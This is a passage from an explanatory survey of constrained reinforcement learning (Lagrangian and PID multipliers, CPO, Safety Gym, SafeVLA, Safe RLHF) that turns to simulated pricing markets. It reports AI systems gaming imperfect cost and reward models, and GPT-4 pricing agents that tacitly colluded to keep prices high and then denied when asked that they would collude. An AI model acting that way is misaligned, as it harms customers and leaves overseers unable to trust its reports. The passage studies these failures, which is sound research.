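Their remedy is to make the multiplier one of the policy's inputs and keep updating it after training. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen short of the requirements. In a test that required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

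### Why the multiplier overshoots

A neural network changes its policy gradually, so it reacts late to a new multiplier. In one experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, after about 382,000 rounds of experience, the multiplier passed the value at which the policy should have changed, but the policy changed about 8,000 rounds later. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so the correction was too strong when it came.

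Stooke and colleagues explain these swings with control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats that act on a measured error. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the limit, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is too high and peaks only when the cost is back at the limit. By then it is so large that it pushes the cost well below the limit. The cost climbs back once the sum has shrunk.

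In the two-action example, let $x = 4p - 1$ be the excess cost, and suppose that both the policy and the multiplier change in small steps. Near the best policy, $x$ then changes at the rate $-a(\lambda - 1)$ for some positive constant $a$, while $\lambda$ changes at the rate $\eta x$. Combining the two gives

$$\ddot{x} = -a\eta\, x,$$

where the dots stand for the second derivative with respect to training time. This is the equation of a weight that bounces on a spring without friction, so the cost swings around the limit for ever.

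Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the current excess as well as to the accumulated sum. If an amount $K_P x$ is added to the multiplier, the equation becomes

$$\ddot{x} = -a\eta\, x - aK_P\,\dot{x}.$$

The new term acts like friction. The swings die down, and $p$ settles at a quarter, the mixture that no fixed penalty could select.

The full rule also includes a term for how fast the cost is rising:

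$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is its running sum, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. With the ordinary method, the amount of hazard contact swung up and down or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations in all four environments they studied closely, over a wide range of step sizes. Without that term, a large step size also stopped the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The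 derivative term could prevent the remaining overshoot.

Others have found the remedy less dependable. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions, even after a lot of tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that the three constants are hard to set and rarely suit more than one task. Their controller starts with the limit at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it, while estimating the disturbances that the changing policy causes. They report 74% fewer violations in their best case.

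### A single update of constrained policy optimisation

In the methods above, the agent may break the limit many times before its multiplier reaches a suitable value. These violations are harmless in a simulation, but they matter for a robot that can damage a factory or a pricing agent that learns from real customers. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy within or close to the limit throughout training.

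To choose a new policy $\pi'$, an algorithm has to predict its reward and cost from data that the current policy $\pi$ collected. CPO does this with the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how much more total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The difference between the two policies is exactly

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

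where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Nobody knows $d^{\pi'}$ without running the new policy. CPO therefore replaces it with $d^{\pi}$, the states that the current policy visits. The result is a surrogate objective, an estimate that stands in for the true one. The same substitution, with a cost advantage $A_C^\pi$, gives a surrogate for the cost.

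The surrogate accounts for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions would lead to. If shop A's current policy never starts a price war, its data contain hardly any days during a price war. The surrogate would then be of little use for evaluating a new policy that started price wars and had to act in them.

The error is small when the policy changes little, so CPO allows only small changes. It measures them with the KL divergence, which model editors also use to test locality. In each state, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$ compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Its average over the states that the current policy visits must not exceed a small number $\delta$. Policies that meet this condition make up the trust region, in which the surrogates are reasonably accurate. Achiam and colleagues took the idea from trust region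 policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm without cost limits that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a way to stabilise training. They set $\delta$ to 0.01. An agent that takes A a quarter of the time could then move to any probability between about 0.19 and 0.31 in one update.

Each update of CPO is meant to solve

$$\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta,$$

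where the bar stands for the average over states. For a network with thousands of weights this is still too hard to solve directly, so CPO simplifies it once more. Let $x$ be the change in the weights, $g$ the gradient of the surrogate reward, $b$ the gradient of the surrogate cost and $e = J_C(\pi) - d$ the current excess, which is negative if there is room to spare. CPO treats reward and cost as linear in $x$ and the divergence as quadratic:

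$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

The matrix $H$ records how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the agent's behaviour. If any step satisfies both conditions, the best one has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b),$$

where $\lambda$ is again the multiplier on the cost and $\kappa$ sets the length of the step. CPO works out both from scratch at every update, so it has no running sum that could lag behind the policy.

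A network with two weights shows what the formula does. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step can have a length of at most 1. Let $g = (4, 3)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, so only the first weight affects the cost, and let the agent be 0.6 below its cost limit. Ignoring the cost, the best step would be $(0.8,\, 0.6)$, which adds 5 to the estimated reward but 0.8 to the cost. CPO instead takes $(0.6,\, 0.8)$, which adds 4.8 to the estimated reward and brings the cost exactly to the limit. The multipliers are $\lambda = 1.75$ and $\kappa = 3.75$.

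Because of the approximations, an update may leave the agent above its limit. If the excess is 0.5, the next step can still remove it, since the first weight can fall by up to 1. If the excess is 1.5, no step inside the trust region is enough. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the recovery step

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region allows. In the example the step is $(-1, 0)$. It reduces the excess to 0.5 and lowers the estimated reward by 4.

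After computing a step, CPO checks it against the recorded data and shortens it until the surrogate cost and the divergence are within their limits. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues also trained a second network to predict how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added that probability to the cost as a safety margin.

### How far one update can break the limit

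Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update that solves the surrogate problem exactly,

$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The number $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

The proof works out how wrong the surrogate can be. It goes wrong only because the new policy visits different states, and how different these can be depends on how much the action probabilities have changed. If $T$ is the average total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the surrogate cost is off by at most

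$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,T.$$

By a standard inequality, $T$ is at most $\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and the trust region keeps the divergence below $\delta$. Replacing $T$ with $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ gives the bound. Errors don't accumulate across updates, because CPO measures the current policy's cost again at each update.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, but the bound can be very loose. With Achiam and colleagues' settings, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows the total discounted cost to reach the limit plus about $5{,}630\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, that total cannot exceed 200 under any policy, so with a limit of 10 the bound guarantees nothing once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.034.

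A shorter horizon makes the permitted excess much smaller, at most $12.7\,\epsilon_C$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Smaller updates help less, because reducing the permitted excess tenfold requires a trust region with a $\delta$ one hundredth the size. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would never break the limit, provided that training starts below it. Its steps would be too small to be practical, so they used CPO, which approximates it.

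### The original experiments

The case for CPO therefore rested mainly on its test results. Achiam and colleagues simulated three robots, which were a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid whose policy received 102 numbers describing its state. In the Circle task, the robot had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower strip. The ant's circle had a radius of 10 and its strip extended 3 units to either side of the centre, so the best safe route left out much of the circle. In the Gather task, the robot received a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb.

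The limits were 5 for the point in Circle and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. In Gather they were 0.1 for the point, or roughly one bomb in ten attempts, and 0.2 for the ant. The researchers did not try the humanoid in Gather. They trained each agent five or ten times from different random starts and compared CPO with TRPO, which ignored the cost, and with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region.

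CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at it in the two tasks with the point agent. TRPO broke the limits, which confirmed that reward and safety conflicted in these tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In the ant's Circle task, it roughly kept to the limit until the ant learnt to run, at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point agent's tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

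These results don't show that CPO is better than every Lagrangian method. The researchers tried two step sizes for the multiplier and used the better one in the comparison, which came three years before the PID version. Stooke and colleagues, who include Achiam, cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, also ranks them above CPO on safety. By 2025, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominated safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use a model of the environment. Work on trust regions has continued too, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reshapes the region so that it contains only safe policies and reports smaller violations than common methods.

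### Averages, estimates and a changing market

CPO limits the expected cost, which is an average over possible runs, so individual runs can cost much more. In the one-step example, the best policy has an expected cost of exactly 1, but each choice costs either 0 or 4. Costs can also vary widely in larger tasks. In a simulated driving task in *Sauté RL*, CPO's average cost during training was 16.75, but one run in ten cost at least 53 and one in a hundred at least 73. If a single bad run is unacceptable, the developer needs a different constraint. *TRC* (2023), for example, limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, with the developer choosing what fraction of outcomes to include. Discounting also reduces the weight of later costs. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a cost incurred 1,000 steps from now counts for less than 1% of the same cost today.

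The guarantee also requires exact values for the current cost and the advantages, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from samples. Suppose an agent takes A a quarter of the time, which puts it at its limit of 1. After 100 choices, its measured average cost could be between about 0.65 and 1.35. If the measured average is 0.65, the algorithm will allow the agent to take A more often. Achiam and colleagues also found that one way of estimating the cost advantages greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO then took unsafe steps.

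In the experiments, each update used 50,000 to 100,000 steps of experience, which is easy to collect in a simulator. Shop A's agent sets one price a day, so it would need about 137 years to collect 50,000 steps. It would have to learn from a simulated market, change its price far more often, or accept much rougher estimates.

Finally, the proof assumes that the environment's probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the same before and after the policy update. The theory behind the Lagrangian method also assumes a single fixed set of probabilities, although the algorithm doesn't need to know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the best penalised score no longer equals the best reward within the limit once the policy has to allow for a range of possible probabilities. For shop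 A, the probabilities include how shop B responds to a price. If shop B's agent is also learning, last month's data no longer reflect how it behaves. Shop A's agent could then exceed its limit without any change to its own policy, because shop B had raised its prices and shop A's policy was to follow.

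## Where is constrained learning used, and do the constraints hold?

Researchers use constrained learning mainly on robots, most of them simulated. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave them a common set of tests. A simple point robot, a small car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching fragile vases, entering marked danger areas or bumping into moving obstacles. Safety Gym counts the time steps in which the robot does something unsafe.

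In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit at 25 for a run of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time being unsafe. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that has no cost limit of its own. These are the averages over all 18 environments, as a proportion of what PPO scored without a limit:

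| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, while CPO exceeded it by more than half as much as PPO trained without a limit. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than those in earlier tests. They also left out the failure-predicting network used in most of the original CPO experiments, so the comparison may understate what the full method can do.

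Meeting the limit sharply reduced the reward of the four-legged robot, which earned between 0 and 5% of its unconstrained reward with the Lagrangian methods. The same robot learnt to walk well without a limit, and the simpler robots were both safe and fairly successful, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning to walk and to avoid hazards at the same time.

### Robots that follow instructions

More recent work applies constraints to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The cost rises by 1 each time the robot does one of five unsafe things: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner, hitting an obstacle it saw earlier but can no longer see, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking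 down a precariously placed object, or touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

They set the limit at 20% of the cost that ordinary reinforcement learning had settled at. For the search task, this comes to 2.32 per run. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run for three ways of training:

| Task | Reward only | Cost subtracted from reward | Limit with a multiplier |
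|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.36 | 75.0%, 4.76 | 86.5%, 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.08 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 92.8%, 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.36 | 45.0%, 18.19 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, the limit reduced total cost by about 84% compared with training on reward alone. Success rates did not fall, unlike in Safety Gym. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues started with a model that had already learnt by imitation to do the tasks some of the time, so it didn't have to learn movement and caution together. They also tried a range of fixed penalties in place of the multiplier, and none that met the limit had as high a success rate.

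The combined task still averaged about eight violations per run. Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained policy on a real two-armed robot in a picking task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no violation rate for the robot test.

### Helpful and harmless answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to combine qualities that can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

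In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The judges agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model $C$ on the harm judgements. $C(x,y)$ is meant to be positive if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful and negative if it is harmless.

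Ideally, $C(x,y)$ would be at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. They enforced this limit with the Lagrangian method.

After three rounds of this training, the proportion of harmful responses from a model with seven billion weights fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' test prompts, and human judges also found its answers more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round brought new human judgements and later rounds added prompts from attacks on the model. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the constraint's effect better. Very high and very low penalties improved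 either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

Researchers still build on this method. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the method's objective as the standard one and uses the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. Others have tried to reduce the computation the method needs, since it requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

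### Too much reward

A limit can also apply to the reward. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond some point higher scores go with worse answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line resembled a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other measures of text quality in place of human ratings.

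When they trained the model on either score alone, text quality rose at first and then fell. They call the score at which it starts to fall the proxy point. One of their methods keeps the model as close as possible to its original version $\pi_0$ while holding each score $v_i$ at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

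Each score has its own multiplier, which pushes the score up when it is below its target and down when it is above. Moskovitz and colleagues report that these constraints improved text quality. But someone has to find the proxy points by measuring real quality during training, and the points depend on each other. The best combination of the two scores differed from the pair of proxy points the researchers found by training on each score alone.

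### Agents that use tools

Developers now often fine-tune language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division can cancel out the multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost penalty, so that raising it has no effect. Suppose two answers earn the same reward but have costs of 0 and 1. After the penalty, their scores differ by $\lambda$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda/2$, so the adjusted scores are $+1$ and $-1$ whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 100.

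Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They standardise reward and cost separately and then apply the multiplier, which gives $+\lambda$ and $-\lambda$ in the example. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, their method satisfied the constraints better and performed at least as well.

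*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied the method to a language-model agent that makes clinical decisions over several turns. The agent was safer than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it still missed 82.1% of the referrals that patients needed. The researchers had capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. A multiplier that reaches its cap becomes a fixed penalty, and the agent can keep exceeding the limit if the extra reward outweighs that penalty.

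Other developers of tool-using agents include safety in the reward. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on whether it uses tools safely, gives them safe inputs, responds safely and is helpful. This made agents safer than standard training did, and their usefulness remained competitive. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also combines several aims in one reward. But rewards of this kind work like a fixed penalty and set no limit on unsafe behaviour.

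### Good averages and bad episodes

Even when a constraint on the average holds, individual runs can be unsafe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that neither Lagrangian methods nor CPO guarantee safety in every run. In Safety Gym, a run with no unsafe steps can offset one with 50. The problem is worse in Safe RLHF because its costs can be negative. With $d = 0$, nine harmless answers that cost $-1$ each offset one harmful answer that costs 9, and making the harmless answers milder allows more harm.

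Zhang and colleagues report that their constraint eliminated runs with a cost above 10 and cut the worst cost by a factor of 35. These results are hard to reconcile with an average cost of about 8 in the combined task, so they may apply only to one of the easier tasks.

One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, but this reduces the reward. The agent from the previous section chooses between action A (reward 10, cost 4) and action B (reward 6, no cost) under a cost limit of 1. If the limit applies to the average of all outcomes, the agent can take A a quarter of the time and earn 7 on average. If it applies to the average of the worst half, the agent can take A only an eighth of the time and earns 6.5. If it applies to the worst tenth, the agent earns 6.1, barely more than the 6 it would earn by always choosing B.

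For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, which Safe RLHF does not do. Even with such a guarantee on its average cost, a model can occasionally produce a very harmful answer.

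A stricter rule doesn't always reduce performance. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training optimizes for reward when the robot can stay safe and focuses on recovery when it is near danger, much as CPO does when no permitted step would meet the limit. Across five benchmarks, the average safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and the success rate was 0.13 higher.

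### Violations during training

An agent can also break its limit many times during training and still meet it by the end. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods with no model of the environment and no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. Even if the simpler robots in their experiments had always kept to the limit of 2.5% unsafe steps, they could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million steps of training.

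This matters more for robots than for chatbots because a robot's unsafe experiments have physical consequences, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains robot policies inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action, and uses those predictions to estimate how unsafe the robot's future behavior would be. The robot can make its mistakes in predicted scenes, but the training can't prevent dangers the world model fails to predict.

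Another remedy is shielding, in which separate software checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. *VLSA* (2025) adds a shield to a finished robot model without retraining it, and argues that constrained training alone can't enforce a firm boundary once the robot is in use. A shield could also run during training. In the two-action example, a shield that blocked A would prevent every violation and reduce the reward from 7 to 6, but it would need to recognise A. *Physical AI* makes a similar point about enforcing safety during both learning and use, noting that the guarantee depends on how accurately the method represents the real situation, which is difficult when a robot handles objects.

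### Costs that measure the wrong thing

Some Safety Gym environments contain a vase, but hitting it doesn't count toward the constraint. A robot could hit the vase in every run and still satisfy the constraint.

Gaps in a constraint are harder to see when its cost function is learnt. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified responses as safe or harmful 86% of the time. If it rates a harmful but helpful answer as harmless, training will favour that answer, because it earns reward without a penalty. The constraint will then appear to hold while harm increases. Similarly, the scores in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments kept rising after the text had got worse.

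Errors in the measured cost also distort the multiplier. Suppose a scorer measures only half the true cost of action A. The agent will then take A half the time, which brings its measured cost to the limit of 1 but its true cost to 2. It earns a reward of 8, compared with 7 under an accurate scorer. If the scorer measured twice the true cost, the agent would be needlessly cautious and earn 6.5.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) found this problem in models that answer questions about images. An off-the-shelf harm scorer was so biased that the bias, rather than the chosen limit, determined what the multiplier did. The researchers labelled a few hundred responses and used them to make the scorer's readings more accurate. They also stopped GRPO from cancelling the multiplier. With both changes, 4.8% of responses to new prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO.

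Developers can also learn constraints from data, as *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) does, because what counts as harmful language depends on context and is hard to write down. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, since a developer who can specify the wrong reward can also specify the wrong cost. They reply that people can teach an agent costs in the same way as rewards, and that a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but a learnt cost can still be inaccurate, and training can over-optimise against a cost model as it can against a reward model.

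### Changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested their robot in homes with different colours, lighting and materials. In the search task, its average cost rose from 1.85 to between 2.49 and 3.21, above the limit of 2.32 under every change. It was still much safer than the robot trained only on reward had been in familiar homes. The constraint also kept the cost low on tasks that the robot could not complete, where it averaged 2.20, compared with 71.68 for the robot trained only on reward.

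More varied training helps. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the usual dangers, its average cost in the search task was 5.01 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. A developer can also leave a margin by setting a stricter limit than necessary. All the visual changes together raised the cost by 73%, so the robot would have to average about 1.3 in familiar homes to stay below 2.32 with those changes. That is close to 1.16, the strictest limit Zhang and colleagues tried, which they say might slightly reduce success.

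Giving a language model tools may be a change of this kind. Dai and colleagues trained and tested their model on single questions and answers, so their results don't show whether it would stay harmless as an agent acting over many steps. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that tools may alter how safely a model behaves, though researchers often treat them as a neutral addition to what it can do.

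### Costs that one agent controls

Constraints have worked best where software can measure the constrained quantity at each step and attribute it to one agent. The Safety Gym simulator records every unsafe step by the only robot in the scene. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses constrained training to shorten a language model's reasoning. Each token is easy to count and comes from the model.

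Attribution is harder when the consequences of a mistake come much later. If a robot turns away from a chair and later backs into it, SafeVLA assigns the cost to the last step, although the error may have come earlier. Zhang and colleagues leave a better way of assigning it to future work. A missed referral is even harder to attribute, because the clinical agent may not go wrong at any single step.

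Shop A's price is easy to observe every day, but how much of it is due to collusion also depends on shop B's policy.

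## How do agents come to collude, and what sustains it?

How much of shop A's price is due to collusion depends on what the shops would charge if they competed. In a real market nobody knows that price, so researchers use simulated markets in which they can calculate it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market from an influential earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two sellers set their prices at the same moment in each of many periods. Supplying one unit costs 1, and at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ the first seller sells

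$$q_1 = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units and earns $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmark prices from this formula. Let $s$ be each seller's share of all potential customers when both charge the same price. The Nash price $p^N$ and the monopoly price $p^M$, which a single owner of both shops would charge, then satisfy

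$$p^N = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s}, \qquad p^M = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-2s}.$$

The formulas differ because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, while an owner of both shops loses only those who stop buying. Since $s$ depends on the price, Garra solves the equations numerically and gets a Nash price of 1.473, at which each seller earns 22.30 per period, and a monopoly price of 1.925, at which each earns 33.75.

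The profit gain places any other outcome on a scale between these two. If both sellers charge 1.603, for example, each earns 27.36, and the gain is

$$\frac{27.36 - 22.30}{33.75 - 22.30} = 0.44.$$

The price has then risen only 29% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, so a modest price rise can bring the sellers a large part of the monopoly profit.

### Why high prices need a threat

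Two sellers at the monopoly price have a reason to undercut each other. If one lowers its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and the other doesn't react, the first seller's profit rises to 41.17 and the other's drops to about 20. Economists usually explain stable high prices by retaliation. Suppose that a price cut sends both sellers back to the Nash price for good. The one that cut its price gains 7.42 once and then loses 11.45 in every later period. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the cut doesn't pay as long as

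$$\frac{33.75}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 41.17 + \frac{\gamma \cdot 22.30}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.30} \approx 0.39.$$

So the sellers needn't be very patient, but each must be able to notice a price cut and must expect the other to retaliate.

### Sellers that learn from profit

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each period it moves one entry a little towards what it has just observed:

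$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the profit, $s'$ the next state and $\eta$ a step size. Most of the time the agent charges the price with the highest entry for the current state, but sometimes it tries one at random. With 15 possible prices and a memory of the last two prices charged, the table has 3,375 entries.

Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages, yet their prices settled above the Nash price. According to Fish and colleagues, the agents punished low prices with low prices of their own, and the punishment faded over several periods until prices recovered.

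This took about a million periods, or about 114 years at one price an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains why it takes so long. An agent has to try every entry in its table many times, which requires random prices. But a rival that sets random prices neither rewards the agent for keeping its price high nor punishes it for cutting, so an agent can learn to collude only once its rival has mostly stopped experimenting.

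Frick repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm that uses neural networks instead of the table, so each observation also updates the estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of agents reached stable high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years if they set one price an hour. They colluded even though soft actor-critic is itself a form of constrained learning, which pursues profit while keeping the policy random enough that the agent continues to explore.

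There is also some evidence from a real market. Frick cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. When both a station and its nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years. Margins did not change significantly where only one station had adopted them.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues put language models into the same market. In each of 300 periods, two copies of GPT-4 saw the prices, sales and profits of up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes they had written to themselves. They didn't know the demand formula, and they could communicate only through their prices. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation. One version of the prompt also told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and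 noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Over 21 runs with each prompt, prices typically ended above the Nash price. The prompt about profitability led to much higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. Some prices under that prompt were above the monopoly price, where both sellers earn less than they could, so the agents were not calculating the best price to agree on. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

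The researchers looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. On average it charged 0.039 more. The increase is less than a tenth of the difference between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it shows that an agent's notes affect the price it sets. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount.

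Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices. With the prompt about profitability, a rival's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the agent's next price, and about half of that cut carried over to the following period. With the other prompt, the associated cut was only 0.02. They see this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, and the response was stronger where prices were higher.

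Still, the measured punishment is mild. If a seller cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period, a response of the measured size would lower its rival's price by 0.027, then by 0.013, and so on. The seller would lose about 2.6 in total, much less than the 7.42 it had gained. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the everyday price changes in these data. If it didn't, the agents were avoiding price cuts for fear of a price war that their rivals would not have started.

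A shop owner can't find out by asking GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When researchers asked it, the answer was no.

### Fragile collusion and accidental high prices

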